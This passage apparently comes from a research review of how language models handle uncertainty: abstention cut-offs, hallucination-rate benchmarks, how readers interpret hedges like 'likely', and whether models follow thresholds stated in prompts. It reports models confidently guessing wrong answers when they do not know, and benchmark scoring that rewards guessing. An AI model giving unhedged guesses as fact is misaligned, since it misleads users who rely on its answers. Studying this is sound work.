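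Their repair starts from a cut-off whose error rate separate data have shown to be comfortably below the target. The designer may then lower it, but only past a limited number of labelled answers. The limit depends on a margin, defined as the share of questions answered multiplied by the gap between the target and the error rate. For the 1,000 questions, a target of 10% and a starting cut-off of 0.95, the margin is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. Under the less cautious of their two conditions, the cut-off can then move past at most 12 answers beyond the 300 already accepted. Even with unlimited data, the extra coverage could not exceed 1.7% of questions, although the true error rates would allow more than 20%.

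That is a lot to give up for a guarantee that holds only on average over the final calibration data. Wang and colleagues report useful gains in coverage on three question sets, but also cautious behaviour where margins are small. For most services, testing cut-offs from strict to lenient is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

In long answers, the system can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of leaving it out, which loses less information. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets the confidence threshold for this similarly, using 30% of each benchmark's prompts for calibration. The error rate on the remaining prompts was close to the target but varied somewhat, which the paper attributes to the small amount of data.

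Every guarantee in this group also assumes that the questions in use resemble the labelled ones.

### How often do current models guess?

Most people use a language model without any external gate, so the model itself determines how often it abstains. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behavior with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools or documents, and a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention.

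The firm's "hallucination rate" has a precise definition, given on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

It's the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. This differs from errors per answer and errors per question, and it excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct. In October 2026 the firm launched version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

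| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. So when they don't know an answer, some leading models guess more than half the time, while others almost never guess. Differences in knowledge alone can't explain a gap this wide. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it gets right.

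In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that guessing by OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with a modest rise in accuracy. Those results predate version 1.1, so they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

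A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. One that always abstained would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model with a high rate can also give fairly reliable answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because that rate is a share of only the few questions it doesn't get right, but only about 13% of all the answers it gives are wrong.

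The net score also rewards a good deal of guessing. It adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so its cut-off is 0.50. On the 1,000 invented questions, a system that answers when its confidence is at least 0.70 has a net score of 49 and a hallucination rate of 26%. If it also answers at 0.50, its net score is still 49, the highest possible, but its hallucination rate rises to 55%. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model is poorly calibrated. It may just answer too readily for a user who minds errors more than the net score penalizes them.

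Fable gives 79 right answers for every 12 wrong ones, so accepting all its answers to questions like these is better than having none as long as an error does less harm than six or seven right answers do good. In the running example, an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the model is worth using as it is. If an error did twenty times as much harm, the model would do more harm than good without a stricter cut-off.

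## What should a hedged answer say, and do readers heed it?

Hedging doesn't change whether an answer is right. If the Simplon Tunnel had opened in 1907, "I think it opened in 1906" would be as wrong as "It opened in 1906". The hedged version does less harm only if the reader checks the date or relies on it less. The payoffs of a hedged answer, *c* and *d*, therefore depend on how readers behave.

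The running example sets *c* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.9, which assumes that every reader takes some notice of the hedge. If half of them treat it as a plain assertion, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4 for that half, so the averages become *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 2.45. The lower cut-off rises from 0.60 to about 0.75, so abstaining is the best choice over a wider range of probabilities. The upper cut-off stays at 0.886 because hedging now reduces both the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one by half as much as before.

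Readers can also overreact and treat a hedged answer as no answer. If half of them do that, *c* and *d* both halve. The lower cut-off stays the same, but the upper one falls because hedging a right answer now loses more of its value.

| How readers treat a hedged answer | *c* | *d* | *L* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heed the hedge | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.886 |
| Half ignore the hedge | 0.8 | 2.45 | 0.75 | 0.886 |
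| Half discard the answer | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.835 |

On the 1,000 invented questions from the previous section, a system that kept its old cut-offs would score 252.5 if half of readers ignored its hedges, compared with 275 if it could only assert or abstain. The lower score comes from the 200 answers with a 0.70 probability of being correct, and withholding them would raise it to 287.5. Hedging those answers scores better than withholding them only if at least 77% of readers heed the hedge.

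A hedge is useful only if it leads readers to discard wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, or to use the answer only where an error would do less harm. If it just makes them discard right and wrong answers at the same rate, hedging is equivalent to asserting some of the time and abstaining the rest, which can never beat the better of the two.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

A reader who notices a hedge still has to work out how much doubt it expresses. In a questionnaire described in an article published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "we believe" or "might". OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec recommends "I believe" and "It might be", which are close to two of the expressions they disagreed on, so "probably" looks like a safer choice.

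*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* puts the usual reading of "likely" at around 70%, which is inside the running example's hedge band. But people differ widely in how they read the word. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, although each tends to be consistent over time.

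Expertise doesn't remove these differences. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters read "likely" as 50% or less. One of them took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to a forecaster.

Readers also take strong phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Fordham Now describes an international survey about a climate report that used "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Most participants took the phrase to mean about 70%. If a system says "very likely" when its probability is 95%, many people may therefore understand it as about 70%.

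### Two official scales

Some organisations have tried to solve this problem by giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, prescribes another.

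| Phrase (IPCC / US intelligence, where they differ) | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

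An answer with a confidence of 0.85 is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on the US scale. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so anything that is very likely is also likely, while the US ranges share only their endpoints.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well the US scale works. They showed 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the probability phrases. The other groups could open a table of definitions, hover over a phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets after it. Participants estimated the lowest, highest and best figures the writers had in mind.

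When people saw only the phrases, the ranges they gave overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The table raised this to only 39% and the hover text to 40%, partly because fewer than half of the people who had these aids used them. Putting the official range in brackets raised it to 66%. Earlier experiments with the IPCC's phrases found a similar gain from brackets but much less overlap overall, about 19% with a linked table and 34% with brackets. Wintle and colleagues think the IPCC's nested ranges may partly explain the lower overlap.

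Each band's phrase should have its own range, and the answer should state that range because most readers won't look it up. Positive wording also helps. The spread of best estimates was about 13 percentage points for "likely" and "very likely" but 21 for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so "It's likely that it opened in 1906" is clearer than "It's unlikely to have opened in any other year".

A single hedging phrase is too coarse when it covers a wide band of probabilities. In the running example, one hedged answer may have a 40% chance of being wrong and another just over 11%. Budescu (2016), a psychologist who ran several of the IPCC experiments, proposed letting authors print a narrower range than the default when their data justify it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". A system with a calibrated estimate for each answer could print a narrower range with every hedged answer.

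Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact if the evidence is overwhelming, which corresponds to asserting. They warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, which calls for a response closer to abstaining. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "I have moderate confidence that it very likely opened in 1906" would break that rule, and few readers could turn it into a probability.

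A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, says that analysts seldom consult the official US scale and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome". This complaint matters less for a response policy, because software can easily apply a scale every time. But the contributor also says that many customers don't need to know whether something is likely or very likely, and that point still applies.

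### Words, numbers, reasons or a vaguer answer

A verbal hedge is only one way to express doubt. If the system's confidence in "1906" is 0.70, it could give any of these replies.

| Form | Reply | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "It probably opened in 1906." | Guess what "probably" means |
| Number | "I'm about 70% sure it opened in 1906." | Decide whether 70% is enough |
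| Source of doubt | "I think 1906, but I may be confusing the opening with the end of the digging." | Check that particular point |
| Less specific answer | "It opened between 1900 and 1910." | Decide whether a range is enough |

Readers don't have to guess how much confidence a number expresses, as they do with words, and models can learn to give numbers about as well as words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compared versions of an open model on three sets of questions and scored them on how closely the confidence they expressed matched the model's own confidence. Versions that gave numbers scored 0.78 to 0.81, versions that put hedges within the sentence scored 0.76 to 0.78, and versions that added a hedge at the end scored 0.73 to 0.74.

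The usual objection to numbers is that they look more precise than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose director introduced numbers and whose members resisted them for this reason. They got used to the numbers over the eight-year trial, and the director reported that analysts' judgements received more attention as a result. OpenAI's 2025 preference is to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, which means giving up the format with the best evidence. That may suit casual conversation, but a service that relies on its hedge band should probably show the number.

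Naming the source of doubt gives the reader something to check. ODNI asks analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in knowledge, and what new evidence would change it. For a language model, a common cause of uncertainty is a conflict between what it has learned and a document it has been given. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) built a system that states what each source supports. The model first writes short notes on what it knows, and a small network estimates how likely each note is to be true. Before answering, the model reads the document alongside the notes, which include verbal hedges that reflect those estimates.

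Pham and Tran tested their system on questions that a Qwen model could answer correctly without help, but gave the model false information. The system's notes, which state the conflict explicitly, raised the model's accuracy from 8% to 67%. They didn't test whether the notes help people, and the hedges would need changing first because they would mislead a person who took them at face value. The system deliberately expresses more confidence in useful notes than the evidence supports, so it presents a useful note with a 50% chance of being true as if the chance were 67%.

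The fourth option is to make the claim vaguer until the system can assert it. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sample 100 answers from a model and group them by meaning. Starting with the most common group, they add the groups closest in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. Another model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, none outside it. They use labelled questions and the *Learn then Test* procedure to choose a share that meets an error target.

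One question asks where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's first answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was the broader "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". Widening the claim to all of Ukraine made it right. Widening answers this way gave a small open model a higher share of right answers on a hard set of factual questions than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. But its answers were less specific, and by a separate measure they became steadily less informative as the error target got stricter.

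The running payoffs show when a vaguer answer is worth giving. Hedging "1906" at 0.70 earns 0.15 on average. Suppose "between 1900 and 1910" has a 0.95 chance of being right, and a wrong range does as much harm as any other wrong assertion. Giving the range is then better than hedging if a right range is worth at least 0.37 to the reader, where the exact year is worth 1. It might well be worth that much to someone placing the tunnel in a history of railways, but not to someone answering a quiz question.

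A range also works for readers who ignore hedges. If half of them do, hedging "1906" loses 0.175 on average, while the value of the range doesn't change. But a vague claim can be useless. Jiang and colleagues turn a wrong answer to "What is the largest US city?" into "A coastal city", which is true of New York but hardly answers the question. Under the IPCC guidance, findings should not be so general that "they lose substantive meaning". Jiang and colleagues found that vaguer claims are more often right, but they didn't test whether readers find them more useful.

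### Matching phrases to probabilities

A system that expresses confidence in words needs a way to choose them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent the meaning of a hedge as a spread of the probabilities readers take it to express, instead of a single number. They describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean is the typical reading, and its concentration is higher when readers agree more.

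They start by building a dictionary of hedges. Language models generate phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", and another model uses each phrase in 20 sentences that nobody can verify, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models then rate how confident each sentence sounds, three times each. Each phrase's curve comes from its roughly 180 ratings.

To hedge a new answer, the system first estimates its confidence as a curve of the same kind. It corrects the curve's mean with Platt scaling, a logistic recalibration, and leaves the concentration unchanged. It then finds the 30 phrases whose means are closest to the corrected mean and keeps the five whose whole curves fit best. A language model rewrites the answer, guided by those five phrases.

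For example, suppose recalibration lowers an answer's mean from 0.90 to 0.75 and its concentration is 20, so its curve has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If two phrases both have a mean of 0.75, but one has a standard deviation of 10 points and the other 20, the system prefers the first. This is sensible for a response policy because a phrase with a wide spread would lead many readers to treat the answer as almost certain.

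In tests on five open models and three question sets, this method reduced calibration error, measured from the wording of the answers, by up to 58%. It did better than asking the model to hedge when uncertain, and better than a version without the dictionary, in which the rewriting model was given the target curve but had to find its own words. So even with the right probability, a language model seems to need help turning it into a phrase.

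The weak point is that language models also stood in for the readers. Their ratings correlated well with human ones, at 0.85, but their instructions included human ratings of common hedges from the same research that supplied the test. They were also instructed to rate any unhedged sentence as close to 100% confident, which real readers may not do. A designer could replace the models' ratings with those of a service's own users and keep the rest of the method. Since a person tends to read a phrase the same way each time, a system could learn a separate dictionary for each regular user, a possibility that *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* also raises.

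### What models do unprompted

Without such a system, people see only the hedges that a model writes in its answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how much those hedges reveal in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked the answers and noted whether each contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

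The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But the models hedged only about one answer in six, and their wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.56.

Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged answers 59.8%. Both rates are below the running example's lower cut-off of 0.60, the second only just, so by that standard the system should have withheld both groups. A reader who trusted the unhedged answers and checked the hedged ones would still have accepted the 40.2% of unhedged answers that were wrong.

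When the question left out a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the question was about, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. A model could have named the source of doubt in a few words, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache."

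The study probably understates the models' tendency to hedge, because the instructions called for concise answers and the raters counted "likely" as a mild qualification, not a hedge. The figures also may not apply to the strongest current systems, since the models were open-weight and had reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. However, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models also favoured helpful, decisive answers over expressing doubt.

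### Do readers act on hedges?

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether hedges change what people do. In their puzzle, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI system which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one.

The researchers recruited 210 adults in the UK and assigned each to one of five groups of 41 to 43 people. Participants read recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 placed pieces, and said whether they would accept each placement, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the placements were right. The groups saw different messages, and one group could also see the AI's board.

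| What participants saw | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on some wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and the board | 30% | 65% |

In the third group, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on 36 wrong placements and no right ones. Acceptance of those placements fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge, so people do heed hedges, though not always. No real system could copy this policy, because it requires the answer key.

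The fourth group saw the same kind of hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was above a threshold. This put hedges on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong placements fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the hedged right ones fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the unhedged wrong placements rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

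These hedges reduced acceptance of right placements by 44% and of wrong ones by 28%, in relative terms. A hedge with that effect is never worth using, whatever the payoffs, because it makes people drop a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. The sample is too small to be sure of the exact effect, but the cause is clear. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on these placements, so it separated right placements from wrong ones no better than chance. Of the placements the model hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% overall.

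This experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with almost random ones. A system whose confidence has some resolution should fall in between. The experiment also measured what people said they would do after seeing recorded exchanges, rather than what they did in a live task.

The precise description helped almost as much as the well-placed hedge. It cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, without making the AI sound less confident. Participants knew which piece they wanted, so a clear description let them spot a mismatch. An exact date or file name is easier to check than a range, so when readers can check a claim themselves, it may be better to give the precise answer than a vaguer one, and to say what to check it against.

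### The case against a hedge band

Critics of hedging can argue that a middle band invites evasion. A system that adds "I think" to every answer never makes a confident mistake, and its developer can point to the hedge whenever an answer is wrong. ODNI warns intelligence analysts against similar evasion, telling them not to avoid difficult judgements "to minimize the risk of being wrong".

Scoring can remove the incentive to hedge everything if it counts hedged errors as errors, with a smaller penalty than for asserted ones. Under the running payoffs, hedging all 1,000 invented questions earns 150 points, compared with 330 for using all three modes, because hedging makes the most reliable answers less useful and lets through answers that the system should withhold.

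The other objection is that hedges are uninformative if every answer has one. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, about 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers, so readers could treat a hedge as a sign that an error was more likely. If the models had hedged every answer, 44% of hedged answers would have been wrong, and readers would have learned nothing from the hedge. They would also learn to ignore it. If they all did, the score of 150 would fall to −500, the same as for asserting everything.

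This is a good reason to hedge selectively, and a developer can check whether a system does by comparing the error rates of its hedged answers and plain assertions. In the running example, hedged answers are wrong 22.5% of the time and plain assertions 5%, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the ratio was 1.6 to 1. If the two rates are close, the hedge doesn't help readers decide what to check, and the developer should improve the confidence estimate or drop the hedge band.

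Even a selective hedge may not justify the extra complexity. If all readers heed it, the hedge band adds 55 points to the 275 the system would score by only asserting or abstaining. If half of them ignore it, the band adds at most 12.5 points, and only if the designer raises the lower cut-off to 0.75. A designer who hasn't tested how users respond should therefore start with that higher cut-off, and could reasonably leave out the hedge band until there is evidence that people act on it.

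## Can a language model apply the cut-offs itself?

A developer can write the cut-off, or the penalty for errors, into the prompt and let the model choose whether to assert, hedge or abstain, instead of comparing its confidence with the cut-offs in an external gate. This requires no labelled answers or extra component, and the developer can change the threshold by editing one sentence. But it is useful only if the model's choices follow the number in the prompt.

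### Telling the model how errors count

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model does best by never abstaining. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argued that models keep guessing partly because this scoring rewards it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

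Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect of abstaining. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracted a point, it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

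Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule alongside the question. The evaluator picks a threshold, *t*, and gives 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives an equivalent rule, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, which is Chow's rule with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. An answer with a 0.80 chance of being right then scores 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 on average, and one with a 0.70 chance scores −0.20. Moon points out that the 2025 preprint printed a penalty of 2 for this threshold. That penalty lowers the break-even probability to 0.67, which conflicts with the 0.75 threshold stated in the prompt.

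In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four frontier models. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

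Stating the rule helped every model, and in all cases but one the models abstained more as *t* rose. But they didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

The consistency check in the last column is a simple external gate. The model answers twice, a further call judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. This check improved every model's score at every penalty, so the models were scoring lower than they could have, even when the prompt stated the rule.

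### Confidence does guide abstention

Models seem to apply a cut-off of their own even when the prompt doesn't specify one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, first with no way to abstain and then with a fifth option for abstaining. They measured its confidence from recalibrated token probabilities in the first round, so that the option to abstain couldn't affect the measurement. In the second round, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%. Confidence predicted its abstentions far better than a question's difficulty or subject did.

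GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but the switch was gradual. According to the fitted curve, it would still abstain on roughly a quarter of questions at 97% confidence and answer roughly a quarter at 57%. The 77% figure is also specific to one prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one) and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". A less cautious prompt might well give a lower figure.

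To test whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

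This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the choice. However, the researchers sorted questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so the push may have acted partly on the inclination to abstain. The experiment also shows that a model can use its confidence and still choose badly. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, and the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%.

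In the last experiment, the prompt told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above *T*%, with *T* running from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with *T*, but loosely. If GPT-4o had followed the instruction, it would have been undecided when *T* equalled its confidence. The fitted relation was instead

*T* = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6.

At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was therefore as likely to abstain as to answer when *T* was 46. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the top threshold. They also dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. The results therefore describe models already known to abstain and, in Gemma's case, a wording chosen because it produced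 abstentions.

### Higher penalties, same behaviour

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and left them to work out the cut-off. The three sets of questions ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The best cut-off rises from 0.09 to 0.99 over that range, but how often the models abstained hardly changed, and neither did their stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

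Wang and colleagues then applied the correct cut-off to each model's stated confidence, as an external gate would. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.537 to −0.087, on a scale that divides points by 1 plus the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, because the gate used their raw stated confidence, which was much too high. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, had an average confidence of 91% and a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

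A more elaborate prompt gave better results. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which puts the cut-off at 0.70. Their prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed five norms, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway to count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

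The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The values in the last column are calculated from the announced payoffs and each row's coverage and error rate.

| Method | Coverage | Selective error rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
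| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Gate on stated confidence, same coverage | 56% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0.40 |

The I-CALM prompt prevented many errors, but GPT-5 mini still answered too often for the stated payoffs. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, below the 70% needed to break even. The plain instruction worked best for this model but is a poor general solution, because with it Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%.

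GPT-5 mini was also I-CALM's weakest case. Zong and colleagues measured how well a model targeted its abstentions as the share of would-be errors it withheld minus the share of would-be correct answers it withheld. Averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative with the same coverage. The payoff for abstaining had the largest effect of any part of the prompt, and the norms helped direct abstentions towards errors.

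Moon interprets the results as showing that the models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Raising the reward from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the best cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80, and so does raising the penalty from 1 to 2, so a system that maximised points would respond equally to either change. A model that responds strongly to one and weakly to the other is reacting to the wording of the scoring rule rather than calculating a cut-off from it.

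### Can these findings all be right?

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence drives abstention, while Wang and colleagues found that abstention doesn't respond to the stakes. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. A model given a fixed prompt tends to decline the questions it is least confident about, but raising the penalty on the same questions may do little to change the confidence level below which it declines. In that case, the model has a cut-off that the developer can't adjust much by changing the penalty.

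A stated number did affect GPT-4o and the four frontier models. They were given the threshold itself, or an abstention reward equal to it, whereas the models in the study by Wang and colleagues were given only a penalty, which they would have had to convert to a threshold. The prompt Wang and colleagues used also asked for a "best answer", which encourages a reply. The need for conversion probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that stated penalties instead of rewards. Differences between the models and question sets may account for the rest.

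### Offering abstention is not setting a threshold

Moon's November 2026 study varied the offer to abstain and the threshold separately. It tested 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four model families at three stages of post-training each. The models answered 500 short questions, half from PopQA and half from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule at different thresholds, with or without a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates.

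| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so the model answered slightly more often under the stricter rule. An evaluator who tested only *t* = 0.75 could easily have concluded from the 91% that the model was applying a strict threshold.

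Moon also tested eight other open models. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, which leaves more room for an increase than a rate of 93%, but their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Other changes of wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the same rule at *t* = 0.75 led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a suggestion to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%.

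According to Moon, a model can benefit from a stated threshold only if it has the option to abstain, applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and both has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it. The added line meets only the first requirement, so Moon tested the other two separately.

One test is to give a model the same question at several thresholds. If its confidence in "1906" is 0.70, it should answer at *t* = 0.5 and abstain at *t* = 0.75 and above. With a different confidence, it would switch at a different point, but it should never return to answering as the threshold rises. A model that abstains at 0.5 and answers at 0.9 can't be following the rule with any fixed confidence, whether or not that confidence is well calibrated. Without the "I abstain" line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40.1%. Some of these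 reversals could come from noise, or from the threshold changing the model's confidence, rather than from a failure to apply the rule.

With the line, reversals were rare because the models abstained on almost everything. They could have been following the rule if they gave nearly every answer a probability below 0.5 of being correct. Those estimates would be poor, however. A gate using recalibrated P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer, could answer 46% of the same questions at *t* = 0.5, and 71% of those answers would be right.

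Another test gives the model the probability, so it doesn't have to estimate one. The prompt shows the model's own answer, states that it has, say, a 70% chance of being correct, gives the rule and asks whether to answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that follows the rule answers when *t* is 0.5 and abstains when *t* is 0.9. Moon's measure is based on comparing such cases with those where both thresholds require the same choice. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule perfectly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The 12 small models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer, so a concrete answer seems to make the rule harder to apply.

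Two mid-sized models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. Yet raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Being able to compare two given numbers is evidently not enough for a model to apply a threshold to ordinary questions.

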